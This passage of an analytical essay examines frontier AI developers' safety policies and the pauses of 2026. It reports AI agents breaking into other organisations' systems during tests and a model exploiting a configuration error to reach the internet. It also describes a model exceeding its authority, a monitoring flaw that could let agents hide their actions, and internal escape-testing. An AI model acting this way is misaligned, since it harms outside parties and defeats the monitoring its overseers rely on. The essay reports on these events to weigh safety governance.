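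Anthropic's staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. At least 200 employees see the full risk reports; until July, all staff with regular clearance did. But the complaints process covers only breaches, so it gives employees no formal way to argue that the policy itself allows too much.

Anthropic also sets the thresholds, and it has had trouble with the one for automated research. In February, a model would cross it by compressing two years of AI progress, at the rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. In July, Anthropic decided that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly sped up research while other factors slowed it, leaving the overall pace steady. If progress would have halved without AI, and AI doubled it again, half of all progress would depend on AI but no model would have crossed the threshold. Anthropic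 says it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The reason is fair, but the threshold would restrict Anthropic's own work, so it is awkward that Anthropic keeps redefining it.

### What made companies stop in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February because of an argument about competition, whereas the pauses that summer followed incidents. In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI had also found early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattack. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer,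 and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources towards safety.

OpenAI also gave some staff a limited power to stop work. If its monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They can act faster than a board or trust could, but only on one activity at a time. Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations during tests, said in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

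In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems and repaired the weaknesses they found. It resumed training on 1 October. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests.

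All of these decisions concerned whether a system was safe enough yet, a question OpenAI could answer by fixing problems. Restricting internet access and repairing software are good reasons to resume training if it stopped because of poor security. These fixes don't address whether people want a system that has to be contained this way, and OpenAI didn't pause training to find out.

Employees had tried to raise the broader issue of pace in a July letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and in September Amodei gave his essay nearly the same title. The similarity suggests that the letter had some influence, although by then the summer's incidents had given him plenty of other reasons to write. The signatories could not stop any work themselves or require anyone to answer them.

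In that essay, Amodei asked companies to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company and can see what it is doing. He also wanted the industry to coordinate its pace and governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic promised to accept the evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's October filing that the company would not carry out the rest of Amodei's proposals alone.

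A pilot review suggests what embedded evaluators could contribute. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. They could find and publish problems that OpenAI had missed, but could not make it wait until they had checked the fixes.

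On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. It commits the companies to checking their work, which presupposes that they will continue it.

Anthropic's decision in November was different because no incident prompted it. Besides delaying its next training run by six weeks, the company paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may help with research on later ones, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants Congress to require. He said the delays were costly. The decision is some evidence against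 Mowshowitz's reading, since Anthropic slowed down without waiting for its rivals, if only for six weeks.

| Decision in 2026 | What set it off | What changed | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February) | An argument about rivals | Narrower promises to delay | Should we continue if others do? |
| OpenAI pauses training (August) | An incident and a possible Critical threshold | Two weeks without some training, longer for the largest run | Is this safe enough yet? |
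| OpenAI pauses training (September) | An incident | 11 days without training its most capable models | Is this safe enough yet? |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Internal tests | No October release | Is this safe enough yet? |
| Anthropic delays its next model (November) | An argument about pace | At least six weeks' delay, and a pause in general releases | How fast should we go? |

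Only the February decision came close to addressing whether to build, and in it Anthropic gave itself more freedom to continue. The longest stated delay was six weeks, far shorter than the year or two that a citizens' assembly and a referendum would need.

Anthropic may yet say more about how quickly AI development should proceed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised a policy framework on the subject in its October roadmap. Such goals aren't binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress, but it sometimes meets them early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on 6 October 2026 the company completed a goal due in January 2027, for an automated system that looks for ways round its biological weapons safeguards.

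### Ethics-washing and the pull of revenue

Critics accuse companies of ethics-washing, or displaying ethical concern to deflect criticism or regulation while changing little. Metzinger used the term in 2019 after serving on a European Union expert group on AI. He complained that industry pressure had led the group to soften its "red lines", the uses of AI it had meant to rule out, and that companies were using ethical debate to delay legislation.

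Google's council fits this description fairly well. The 2026 pauses fit it less well, because a company that only wanted to look careful could have found a cheaper way. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's stricter security caused significant costs and delays to its research, and that the new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of whatever it covered.

The cost of a pause doesn't show that the motive was ethical. A company whose agents break into other firms risks lawsuits and losing customers, so a purely selfish board would also have ordered a pause. OpenAI also moved much of the computing power it withdrew from Astra-class models in August to other models. There would be clearer evidence of ethical deliberation if a company gave up something profitable that posed no threat to the company itself. Anthropic's November delay is perhaps the nearest case, though it also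 serves the company's interests by protecting its models from theft.

Amodei has called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap". Quartz remarked that the January essay where he wrote this also "reads as a positioning statement". The essay could be both a sincere warning and positioning, because a company that sells models to cautious businesses benefits from appearing more worried than its rivals.

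Anthropic's finances put it under strong pressure to keep building. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company's October filing lists $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts all its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so at that rate the leases alone equal about six years of sales. Anthropic can meet those commitments only if it grows a great deal, which probably means selling more capable models. Mowshowitz also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. Amodei has asked Congress to slow down this same process, known as recursive self-improvement.

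Anthropic's founders can outvote ordinary shareholders, and the company has warned investors that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. The founders have also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which weakens their financial motive. But Anthropic still has to pay for data centres, and it can't ignore investors while it needs their patience. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to spend its first years on the stock market asking for that patience while it burns billions. Its value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading, 19 November, and had fallen to about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month.

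Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told reporters that the real test will come when serving the public becomes costly. A six-week delay is a relatively small sacrifice. Withholding a finished model while a rival sold a similar one would be a much harder test, and Anthropic's current policy doesn't require it to wait in that situation.

### Whether a careful developer does more good by taking part

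Anthropic defends its existence on the premise that other companies can and will build powerful AI. If so, Amodei argues, how each company builds it "matters enormously". A careful company at the frontier can study the strongest models, show that precautions are affordable, and give legislators something to copy. He calls this a race to the top. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

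Anthropic says that its safety policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union have since started to require such frameworks. It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway, because the British government was also asking companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Anthropic also admits that the policy's thresholds did little to create agreement about the risks.

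The argument also holds only if the company's presence doesn't speed up everyone else too much. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages others to do both. Suppose a launch today would carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic's example leads everyone to take precautions that cut this risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent. Suppose also that competition from Anthropic has brought the launch forward by a year, and that a year of safety research would have cut the risk by the same amount. Without Anthropic, the world would then have launched a year later at the same 18 per cent risk, so the company would have made nobody safer. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic's example reduces risk or how much its competition speeds up development.

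Mowshowitz adds that a company can race to the top from second place, which he says Amodei concedes. This is a strong argument against being first, though not for abstaining. A developer slightly behind the leader could still test powerful models and influence rivals without advancing the frontier. It would have less revenue and might have more trouble recruiting, and if it fell too far behind, it could no longer study the most dangerous systems. But METR and Redwood found flaws in OpenAI's systems without building a frontier model, so at least some of this work depends on access to the systems rather than on competing.

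Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. For example, it held back its first Claude model in 2022, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Supporters of participation can cite this as evidence that one company achieves little by holding back, but it is equally good evidence that a careful company near the frontier can't keep others from accelerating.

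The same reasoning has produced several of the competitors. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google to develop AGI safely. Some of OpenAI's senior staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted to be more careful. Each group may have been right to worry, but each new company gave the existing ones another rival to keep up with.
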